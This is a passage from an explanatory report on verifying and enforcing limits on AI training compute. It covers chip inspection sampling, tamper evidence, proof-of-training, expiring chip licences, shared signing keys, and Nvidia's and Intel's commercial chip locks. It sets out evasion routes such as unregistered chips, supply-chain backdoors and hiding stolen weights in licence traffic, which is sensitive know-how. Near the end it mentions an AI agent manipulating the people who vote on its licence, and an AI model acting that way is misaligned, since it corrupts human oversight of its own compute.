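The figures are for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a breach. The scheme needs few inspections to catch the largest runs, but too many to be practical for small ones. To enforce a limit at GPT-3's size, inspectors would have to check about a quarter of a stock of 100,000 chips every year.

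An owner gains little by training on fewer chips for longer, because inspectors get more rounds in which to find those chips. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the chips save just as many snapshots in total and there are more chips that could reveal the run.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of $10^{25}$ operations. This would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, it would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Checking four chips a day seems feasible if the chips come to a central site, but not if the inspector has to travel to them.

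### What the calculation takes for granted

The sampling formula assumes that every chip is on the register. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, leaves 1,000 off the register and trains only on those 1,000. An inspector could check all 99,000 registered chips and find nothing. Shavit thinks new chips can be counted at the factories that make them, since fewer than two dozen factories in the world could do so in 2023. But chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments may never find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might still be able to trace the owners and locations of many existing chips.

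*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so an owner could push a run over the limit by adding old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster. A regulator who only adds up the hours registered chips run would miss the extra computation. This tactic should work less well against Shavit's scheme, because a shard saved on a registered chip results from the whole run, including the steps computed elsewhere, and the transcript has to account for all those steps.

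The logs also have to be intact, or any tampering has to be detectable. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that is very hard to hide. Finding a damaged chip would catch the owner just as surely as finding a forbidden shard. Tampering is harder to detect if the chipmaker is secretly working with the owner, because the chipmaker could sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging without leaving any visible sign on the chip.

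The inspector must also be free to pick any chip. This is difficult because AI chips do other work too, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish that work from training. Shavit concludes that until it can, some chips will have to be exempt and the guarantee will cover only the rest. A cheating owner would then train on the exempt chips.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the 95% is only the chance that the inspector has the right chip. The inspector still has to show that the owner's transcript is false. If replay exposed only half of forged transcripts, the overall chance of catching the owner would fall to about 48%.

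### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Shavit takes the IAEA as a model. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states declare their nuclear material and the IAEA keeps accounts of it. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits, and inspectors compare what they find with the accounts, but none of this stops a centrifuge from running. The goal is *timely detection*, which means discovering that material is missing early enough for other states to act before someone makes a weapon from it.

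In Shavit's scheme, the chip register replaces the material accounts used in nuclear inspections, tamper-evident packaging replaces the seals, and inspectors sample chips instead of uranium. Both systems need the consent of the inspected party. A chip owner can turn an inspector away, but Shavit notes that refusing would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

Ansari finds the nuclear comparison useful but lists several limits. Detectors at a border can pick up radiation from nuclear material, but chips give off nothing comparable. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has gaps. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

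Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the standard by considering who might attack the chips. Commercial firms will mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware and secure boot can deal with most of those. Well-funded groups outside government might also attack the hardware, for instance by disturbing a chip's voltage to corrupt a check. Against both groups, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits with a beam of ions, and Ansari doesn't expect any protection to keep it out. But these attacks work on one chip at a time, and attacking thousands would be too expensive even for a state. Ansari concludes that hardware doesn't need to withstand a state's attack as long as the attack leaves evidence that someone can find later.

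This argument works well with random sampling. With 771 inspections a year and 100,000 chips, an inspector would reach any particular chip about once every 130 years. A state that altered a single chip would almost certainly go undetected, but it would be caught if it altered the thousands it needed for a large training run. Tamper evidence is therefore a good standard for catching large training runs, but a poor one when a single compromised chip is enough, as with a stolen key that can sign forged attestations.

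Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A back door added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run from the start, so inspectors would find every seal intact.

### When detection comes too late

Tamper evidence also protects less when a breach cannot be reversed. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day, so they could reach twice the EU's threshold in 2.3 days. Real training runs fall short of full speed, so a week may be more realistic. If the owner uses all its chips for this and then returns them to permitted work, the sampling formula gives a better than 99% chance that an inspector finds an incriminating snapshot, assuming about 63 inspections a month. But the inspection could come weeks after the model is finished. By then, as Shavit acknowledges, the owner could have copied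 the weights without anyone noticing, and others could be running the model on ordinary consumer hardware.

Someone who diverts uranium usually has more work to do before they have a weapon, which gives inspectors time, but a finished AI model may be usable immediately. Evidence found after training can still support fines or sanctions. The threat of these may deter a company that wants to stay in business, but is less likely to deter a government that thinks the model is worth the penalty.

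Shavit suggests catching runs before they finish by setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sampling continuously. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the limit takes about ten times as many inspections. This approach helps against a run lasting several months, but monthly inspections would still miss a week-long run.

Sensors outside the chip could detect hidden training sooner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can detect training in a facility whose operator claims it only runs finished models. The meter detects most long, disguised training runs within a day, which is early enough to stop a run that takes months. The only disguise that makes it less effective is varying the amount of real work in each training step. In a facility permitted to train models, however, the meter can't show whether a run breaks a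 rule on data or total computation, so the inspector would still need the transcript.

Tamper-evident records are therefore enough for rules where a breach builds up slowly or where a penalty can make up for the harm. They are not enough on their own where a single quick run could cause irreversible harm, and this is where the argument for a chip that refuses to start without permission is strongest.

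### Proofs that nobody can yet rely on

Replay works less well against a model's owner than against a thief. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who had the finished model but not its training history. Shavit considers a cheating owner, who has the true history, can edit it, and might willingly spend more on a forgery than on the original training. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning check.

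Shavit calls the stronger test a *proof-of-training-transcript*. It would have to be easy to run and very hard to fool, and no known method provably achieves both. An owner might try to fool the test by claiming that a snapshot shows only a run's initial random weights, or by reporting one long run as several short ones. Requiring every run to start from weights generated by a known formula and a short seed rules out both tricks. The chip could also log a hash of the planned data before training starts, when the owner cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will record. Logging the data in advance is harder for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions and much of the data doesn't exist beforehand.

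*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) made some progress on this. In its method, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance. A verifier can also test whether a particular item was in the training data, because a model briefly fits recently seen data too closely. These checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but that doesn't show whether they would catch new attacks, which a state could develop in secret. In April 2026, Ansari still rated proof-of-training as needing research and lacking working prototypes.

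A *zero-knowledge proof* would let an owner prove a claim about a training run mathematically without revealing the data or the weights, so the two sides would not need a shared cluster. Such proofs are much harder for training than for running a finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training adds gradients (the calculated changes to the weights), the training algorithm's stored state and random sampling, which greatly enlarge the computation to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as just beginning to reach prototypes.

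In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still described proving the full training process as requiring too much computation to be practical for large language models. Its system instead proves how well a finished model performs on chosen text, without revealing the model's weights. For the operations measured, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. The proof could therefore support a rule about what a model can do, but not a limit on training computation or a ban on certain training data.

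Attestation across multiple chips has advanced. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads spread over several of them. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described multi-GPU systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and let a remote party verify the whole system. But a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and O'Gara and colleagues list attestation at that scale as an open problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also finds that work on confidential computing concentrates on running finished models rather than training them.

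Some researchers try to avoid trusting the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the traffic so that a verifier could later check it against the work the owner declared. This would remove the need for logging firmware on every chip, but the device is only an outline of a design so far. The proposal also leaves open how to decide whether the declared work complies with the rules. A verifier would still need the developer's code to replay the work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a major drawback because the code is sensitive.

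Expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board suggests starting with self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify. Shavit similarly suggests that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs now. This would make it harder for a company to rewrite the history of the runs it had declared, though it wouldn't prove that the company had no secret runs.

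## Operating licences that expire

A chip that needs an operating licence stops or slows down without a valid one. The licence therefore acts sooner than a training record, which helps an inspector only after the chips have done the work. The most developed scheme is *offline licensing*, which CNAS and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, both described in 2024. A regulator licenses each chip to do a set amount of work, after which the chip needs a new licence. The chip can check the licence itself, without a network connection.

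A regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. A command to switch off might never arrive, since a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its licence.

### How a chip uses up its licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the steps for a version that runs in a chip's firmware. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's ID $d$, a licence number $j$, an allowance $A$ and the regulator's signature $\sigma$.

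1. The owner collects the IDs of its chips and applies to the regulator, by email or through a website. The regulator can also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key. The owner loads the file onto the chip, if necessary from a storage device that someone carries into the building.
3. The chip checks $\sigma$ with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that $d$ is its own ID, that $j$ is higher than the number of any licence it has already used, and that $A$ is a sensible amount.
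4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records $j$ and adds $A$ to its remaining balance $B$.
5. The chip reduces $B$ as it works. When $B$ reaches zero, it halts and looks in its memory for another unused licence. If there isn't one, it reports an error and does no more computation until the owner supplies one.

The check on $d$ stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the check on $j$ stops the owner from using it twice. The owner also can't raise $A$, because the signature would no longer match the file.

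Suppose the allowance counts operations. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, about the top speed of an H100, would use up an allowance of $10^{21}$ in

$$\frac{10^{21}}{10^{15}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}.$$

Real workloads run below top speed. At 40% of it, the same allowance would last 29 days.

Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles instead, which more closely track how long a chip has been in use. Every AI chip can count them, and many probably have several clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use those up in 6.8 days, however much useful work it did.

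### RAND's version and the firmware version

In RAND's version, as Ansari reports, a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 2,400 chips from the Malaysian smuggling case would then do the work of 24 licensed ones. Intel already sells processor features under a similar licence. RAND also notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that a licence could cap these counts if Nvidia added some logic. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a lock against a determined attacker.

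Petrie's firmware design needs three security features that are fairly common on existing chips. Secure boot stops an owner from loading firmware that lacks the lock. Rollback protection uses a counter that only goes up to stop the chip from going back to older firmware that the maker signed before the lock existed. Permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite stores the chip's ID and the number of the last licence it used. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory is free.

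In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and that existing chips could have the lock within a year. The estimate was rough, and the chips' internal designs are not public. In April 2026 Ansari still judged that such locks needed research before they could withstand attacks by a state, and cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes.

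An update can lock only the chips that receive it. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install the update, or make installing it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. The chip could then attest that it has the new firmware and can't return to the old version. These measures might work on a large cloud company, but someone who already has smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and a strong reason to refuse the update.

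The firmware version is also vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's readings, or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie, like Ansari, thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A software flaw is more dangerous because exploiting it on more chips takes almost no extra effort. If the maker signs firmware with a flaw in the lock, an owner whose chips run that firmware can exploit the flaw indefinitely by refusing later updates.

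### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across the chip so that no single circuit controls it. Thousands of small *security blocks* each check their own licences and control a simple but necessary part of the chip's work. One block might do part of an addition, while another might send data left or right according to the first bit of its address. If a block runs out of allowance, its part of the chip stops working and the chip's computation goes wrong.

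A block starts with an allowance of zero every time the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. Because each licence is tied to a new random number, the block doesn't need to keep a record of old licences.

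The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and the random-number generator can need as few as 70. Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, this gives

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = \frac{4 \times 10^8}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\% .$$

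That figure is a share of the transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else. Even if they took up several times that share, they would be a small part of the chip. Petrie expects it to be harder to fit them into the physical layout without slowing the surrounding circuits.

Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which could spend up to $100,000 on each. It might try to edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve features as small as those on current AI chips. The work would also be very slow because of the number of blocks. At one minute per edit, disabling 10,000 blocks would take a week for one chip, and one machine would need about 190 years for 10,000 chips.

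Repeating the block protects much less against a flaw that every copy shares. If the signature check contains a logical error, a single exploit may unlock all 10,000 blocks. A quantum computer that could work out the private key from the public one would have the same effect. Petrie proposes putting several designs on each chip, including some that use other kinds of cryptography and some that use none. A block without cryptography would share a long secret with the regulator, and each licence would have to reveal the bits that the block selected. In Petrie's example, this could expose half of a 10,000-bit secret within five years.

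The mixture would also help tie licences to particular chips, because some of Petrie's alternative blocks have a permanent ID or a secret key of their own. The main type of block holds no secret that could prove its identity, and a random number doesn't identify the chip that produced it. With that block alone, an approved company could send in numbers from smuggled chips and get valid licences back. The regulator could limit the company to as many licences as it has declared chips, but the company could leave its own chips idle and run the smuggled ones.

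| | RAND's version | Petrie's firmware design | Petrie's embedded design |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the allowance runs out | The chip falls to 1% of its performance | The chip halts | Parts of the chip stop and its results become useless |
| Protection against reused licences | Not specified in Ansari's account | A permanent record of the last licence number | A new random number for each licence |
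| Work on the chip | Existing counters with some added logic | A firmware update | A new chip design |
| Main weakness | Firmware can reach the counters | Physical attacks and flaws in signed firmware | Flaws that every block shares |

The embedded design is by far the strongest against physical attack, but it would also take the longest to deploy. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security for on-chip mechanisms in general, and Ansari reports an estimate of four more years for the mechanisms to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. They could spread faster if sales keep growing. Petrie cites a finding by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would supply a sixteenth of the total after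 40 months.

### Short licences and late renewals

A regulator who wants tight control will prefer short licences, because a diverted chip keeps running until its allowance runs out. That allowance also protects an honest owner when a renewal is late. If every chip always holds at least $b$ days of allowance, an interruption to renewals shorter than $b$ days does no harm, but a chip the regulator wants to stop will also run for at least $b$ more days.

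Suppose a data centre renews its licences only as they run out, with the renewal dates spread evenly, and the regulator's office goes offline for a week. If the licences last 30 days, about 23% of the chips stop before service returns, while if they last three days, all the chips have stopped by the third day. A training run that needs every chip can halt when the first one stops, so even 30-day licences may not help it much.

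Petrie's embedded design uses licences that last for days, with emergency routes such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device. Even during normal renewals, an attacker could try to smuggle stolen model weights out of an isolated data centre by hiding them among the random numbers the chips send, which look just like encrypted data. Each random number is 16 bytes long, so a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes per renewal, and 100,000 such chips send 16 gigabytes. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need.)

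Longer licences don't help a chip that loses power, because in the embedded design every block resets to zero. The chip can't restart until it has sent new random numbers to the regulator and received licences in return. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, the data centre stays down until the network or an emergency route works, even if the power returns first.

A single power cut is less disruptive in the firmware version because a chip can keep spare licences in memory and loses only what remains of the current one. But an owner can also stockpile spare licences and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator send more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

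Secure memory limits how short a firmware licence can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore, and estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse and a chip has 100 left, licences must last 18 days on average to cover five years. Restarts use up fuses too, because each restart wastes the rest of a licence. If the memory is too small, the chip can instead request a new signature each time it starts, but power cuts then cause the same problem as in the embedded design.

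Even a short licence can cover a lot of computation when an owner has many chips. An owner with 100,000 chips, each licensed for $10^{21}$ operations, can run $10^{26}$ in total, ten times the EU's threshold, and could finish a forbidden training run before the first renewal. To hold the total for each round of licences to $10^{25}$, the regulator would have to limit each chip to $10^{20}$ operations, about 28 hours of use at full speed. The owner could still continue the run on the next round of licences, because the regulator can't tell from a request for more operations what the last ones were used for.

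Licences alone are therefore much better at stopping the wrong people from using chips than at stopping approved owners from doing forbidden work. To stop forbidden work, the regulator needs evidence, such as the training records in Shavit's scheme, and has to make renewal depend on it. CNAS describes a similar use of operating licences, as a response when a chip's user refuses a legally required check. Petrie suggests that later versions of the embedded design might permit only certain model weights or approved workloads, but that would require far more than a counter and a signature check.

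### Limits on the links between chips

RAND's report also proposes a restriction called *Fixed Set*, which limits how many chips can work together at high speed. A group of preapproved chips, or *pod*, can exchange data over fast links, but their connections to chips outside the pod are slow. Ansari describes a related idea, raised in a BIS request for comment, that would have capped traffic outside the pod at less than 1 gigabyte a second. A small pod could still run finished models, but its owner would struggle to combine it with others for a large training run.

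Unlike an operating licence, a fixed set needs no regular renewal, so a network failure can't stop the chips and nobody can shut them down by withholding a signature. Fixed sets would also make smuggling in small batches less useful, since chips from different pods couldn't form one fast cluster. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and slower links as possible ways to make a chip less useful in restricted regions. Overall, it proposes expanding export controls only for less secure chips.

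The restriction depends on large training runs needing fast links. During training, chips repeatedly exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes and would take 200 seconds to send over a single link of 1 gigabyte per second. If the chips had to send a full set after every training step, they could spend most of their time waiting.

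Newer methods exchange far less data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed by two orders of magnitude while the model performed about as well. That reduction would bring the average in the example down from 200 seconds a step to two. Ansari adds that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, so they don't prove that the largest runs can do without fast links, but they weaken the case for spending years designing a limit into new chips.

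A lower cap might restore some of the effect, but it would also interfere with scientific computing that needs large clusters. Ansari found no quantitative study of what speed would block frontier training but still permit this scientific work. Regulators could require slow cables between pods without waiting for new chips, but someone would have to inspect the cables, and the chip itself would no longer enforce the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that fixed sets make sense only alongside mechanisms that limit total computation, because an owner can split a large run into smaller tasks that each fit within a pod.

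### Licences as an international pause

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, propose offline licensing as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system to stop AI training above a set amount of computation. A national regulator or a treaty body would set each operator's quota and issue the licences. Renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the issuer could refuse one if a chip moved to a prohibited country or came under a banned user's control. If governments agreed that further training was too dangerous, the issuer could stop renewals much more widely.

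Besides licences, the proposal includes a register of chips, identity checks on customers, limits on chip production and export controls. For the threshold, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention figures such as $10^{25}$ operations, which experts would lower as developers found ways to build equally capable models with less computation. They rate firmware licences as easy to introduce but poor at resisting tampering, and acknowledge that the political agreement for a pause does not yet exist.

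A pause based on licences would take effect only as existing licences ran out. Suppose 100,000 chips have allowances of $10^{21}$ operations and are on average halfway through them when renewals stop. They could still perform $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, five times the EU's threshold. At full speed, the last chips would stop after 11.6 days, or later if licences had been stockpiled. Shorter licences would make a pause take effect sooner, but would also make accidental stoppages more common in the years before a pause was needed.

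A basic licence limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes, so refusing renewals would shut down climate models and finished AI services along with dangerous training. The issuer could reduce quotas instead of cutting them to zero, but running a popular AI service can take a great deal of computation, and an operator might use a quota that large to train a model instead. To pause only training, the issuer would need some way to check what the chips were doing.

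Unlocked chips would keep working during a pause. Most of the world's chips would be unlocked at first, so the pause would mainly affect owners who had accepted the lock. It would also make unlocked chips more valuable, including any that attackers had unlocked.

### Who would hold the keys

CNAS suggests that the chip's maker or a regulator hold the private key that signs licences. Petrie argues against the maker because it would have a conflict of interest, much like Nvidia's over location reports, but thinks the maker could deliver licences signed by a regulator.

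If a thief steals the private key, they can make unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. In the embedded design, the matching public key is part of the circuitry, so nobody can replace it after a theft. Losing the private key is just as serious, because if every copy is destroyed, the chips stop permanently once their allowances run out. Keeping backup copies in several places guards against that, but it also creates more opportunities for theft.

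Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political rather than technical. Whoever can refuse licences can switch off another country's AI industry, and many governments would not accept a foreign party having that power. A government that depended on American-approved licences, for example, would have to consider that its data centres might be shut down during a trade dispute.

The usual reply is to divide the power among several governments. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, and Ansari reports a proposal for approval by all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. If a licence needs $k$ signatures from $n$ governments, it takes $n-k+1$ refusals to stop a chip and $k$ stolen keys to forge a licence. With five governments, the choices include:

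| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals that stop a chip | Stolen keys that unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures makes the sovereignty problem worse, because any one government could then stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a majority is enough, no government can do this alone, but three allies could refuse to license the other two's chips. A state that expects to be in the minority would gain little from having a key.

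Ansari also mentions requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable a chip. If chips stop by default, requiring all of them to agree means that any one government can keep the chips running, as in the last row of the table. No government could then have its chips disabled by the others, but a pause would fail if one government kept signing, and a thief would need only one key to keep chips running. Every choice of $k$ involves this trade-off, because making it harder for governments to stop a chip always makes it easier to keep a forbidden one running.

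A slow reply from a government has the same effect as a refusal, because the chip detects only that a signature is missing. Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems of shared control, along with how to choose the governments and manage their keys. Ansari found no prototype for shared approval of large training runs.

Shared signatures have a further weakness in the firmware design, because the chip's maker signs the firmware that contains the regulators' public keys. The maker could issue an update, perhaps on the US government's orders, that replaced those keys with its own. The embedded design prevents this by building the keys into the circuit, which makes it the better choice for a treaty. Other governments would still have to confirm that the factory had built the design they agreed to. To check this, Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips.

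Governments could also give key holders less discretion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers international agreements based on verification or on a fixed set of rules, possibly supplemented by discretionary enforcement. Under fixed rules, governments would negotiate the conditions before anyone built them into the chips, and no one would have to approve each renewal.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) instead proposes giving the people affected by an AI agent a say in whether it is licensed. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributors can outweigh one large one. Five supporters who give 4 each score $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$, while a single objector who gives 36 scores 36. If the supporters are far enough ahead, the agent gets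 a signed licence for a limited amount of computation. The process does not cover catastrophic and irreversible harms, which fall under a separate safety limit that no vote can raise. Chandra and colleagues regard the agent's ability to manipulate its voters as the main unsolved problem.

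## Restrictions already sold in commercial chips

Operating licences for AI chips are still proposals, but chipmakers have already sold restricted chips for commercial reasons. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when used to mine cryptocurrency, and in 2023 Intel launched server processors with some features locked until the customer paid. Miners restored full speed on most of Nvidia's limited cards within 15 months. Nobody seems to have broken Intel's lock before Intel abandoned it, apparently because customers disliked it.

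### Nvidia's limit on mining

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by *mining*, in which computers competed to solve puzzles. Graphics cards were good at this, so miners bought gaming cards in bulk during the boom that began in late 2020, when chips were already scarce. A card's *hash rate* is the number of solutions it tries per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

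On 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by around 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports a drop from 40–45 MH/s to 20–25 MH/s. Games still ran at full speed, and so did the mining of many other currencies.

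Nvidia said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers. In the same announcement, it launched a line of processors made only for mining. Wuebbling wrote that these processors did not meet the specifications for gaming cards and so would not reduce the supply of those cards.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, put the profit from mining on an RTX 3060 without the limit at around $5 a day. The limit halved mining speed, and so halved earnings, but probably reduced the electricity bill by no more than half. It therefore cost miners at least $2.50 a day for each card, or about $900 a year if prices had held.

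### How the limit failed

At launch, Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limit. The limit first failed in March 2021, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, when Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Some owners could then mine at full speed.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The cards accepted it because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and as Smith pointed out, it had no expiry date. Petrie warns of the same weakness in firmware licences. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

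Nvidia's repair covered only new cards, so cards that people already owned could keep using the faulty driver. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver and would not work with the faulty one. Smith's educated guess was that Nvidia had burned one or two fuses in the new chips to stop them from running with older firmware.

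According to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia was also extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards from late May 2021, with a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the box. Cards already sold were again unaffected.

Mining software soon recovered up to two-fifths of the speed Nvidia had withheld. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (August 2021) reported an increase from 50% to between 68% and 70% of a card's full rate.

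On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that its program restored full speed on all the limited cards except two newer models with a third version of the limiter. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* advised caution because TechRadar had no limited card on which to test the claim, but TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported an independent confirmation. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported that NiceHash could restore 90% of the speed on the two newer models.

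By then the reason for the limit was disappearing. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and in October Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that an RTX 3080 Ti mining a similar currency went from 75 to 103 MH/s with the new driver. The card would have needed about 600 MH/s to come close to covering its electricity cost.

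TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called the limiter's removal an attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer's view, that few miners were left to buy the cards, is more convincing.

It is hard to tell whether the mining limit got more cards to gamers. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought the limit made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners, even though miners broke it. That is plausible, since most limited cards mined below full speed for nearly a year. But card prices also fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value, and nobody seems to have separated the effect of the limit from the effect of that decline.

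The limit also benefited from lucky timing, because Ethereum mining ended about four months after NiceHash's announcement. A restriction only has to last as long as people have a reason to remove it, which could be several years for a smuggled AI chip.

### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand let customers pay to lift a restriction on Intel server processors. Intel launched it in January 2023 with the fourth generation of Xeon processors, after trials with some customers on the two previous generations. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) reports that 36 of the 52 new models supported it and that these cost between $624 and $10,710.

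The locked features were mostly *accelerators*, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as compressing data or searching a database. Without a licence, the processor still ran ordinary software. Intel's customers could pay according to use or buy a one-time licence, either when the processor was made or later.

To activate a feature after purchase, the customer ordered it from a supplier and received a code by email. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, the customer then entered the code and the processor's identification number on a website, which produced an activation key for that processor. The customer installed the key and restarted the machine. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists error messages for a key with the wrong processor number and for a processor with no memory left for licences.

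The processor authenticated each licence using a certificate in its own permanent memory, according to Intel's driver notes in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* on the Linux kernel mailing list. Petrie's firmware design has a similar licence check, but Intel's one-time licence had no allowance to use up. Intel On Demand also included a reporting mechanism. Its pay-per-use version relied on a meter in the processor that recorded how long each feature had been active, and the processor could attest to the readings.

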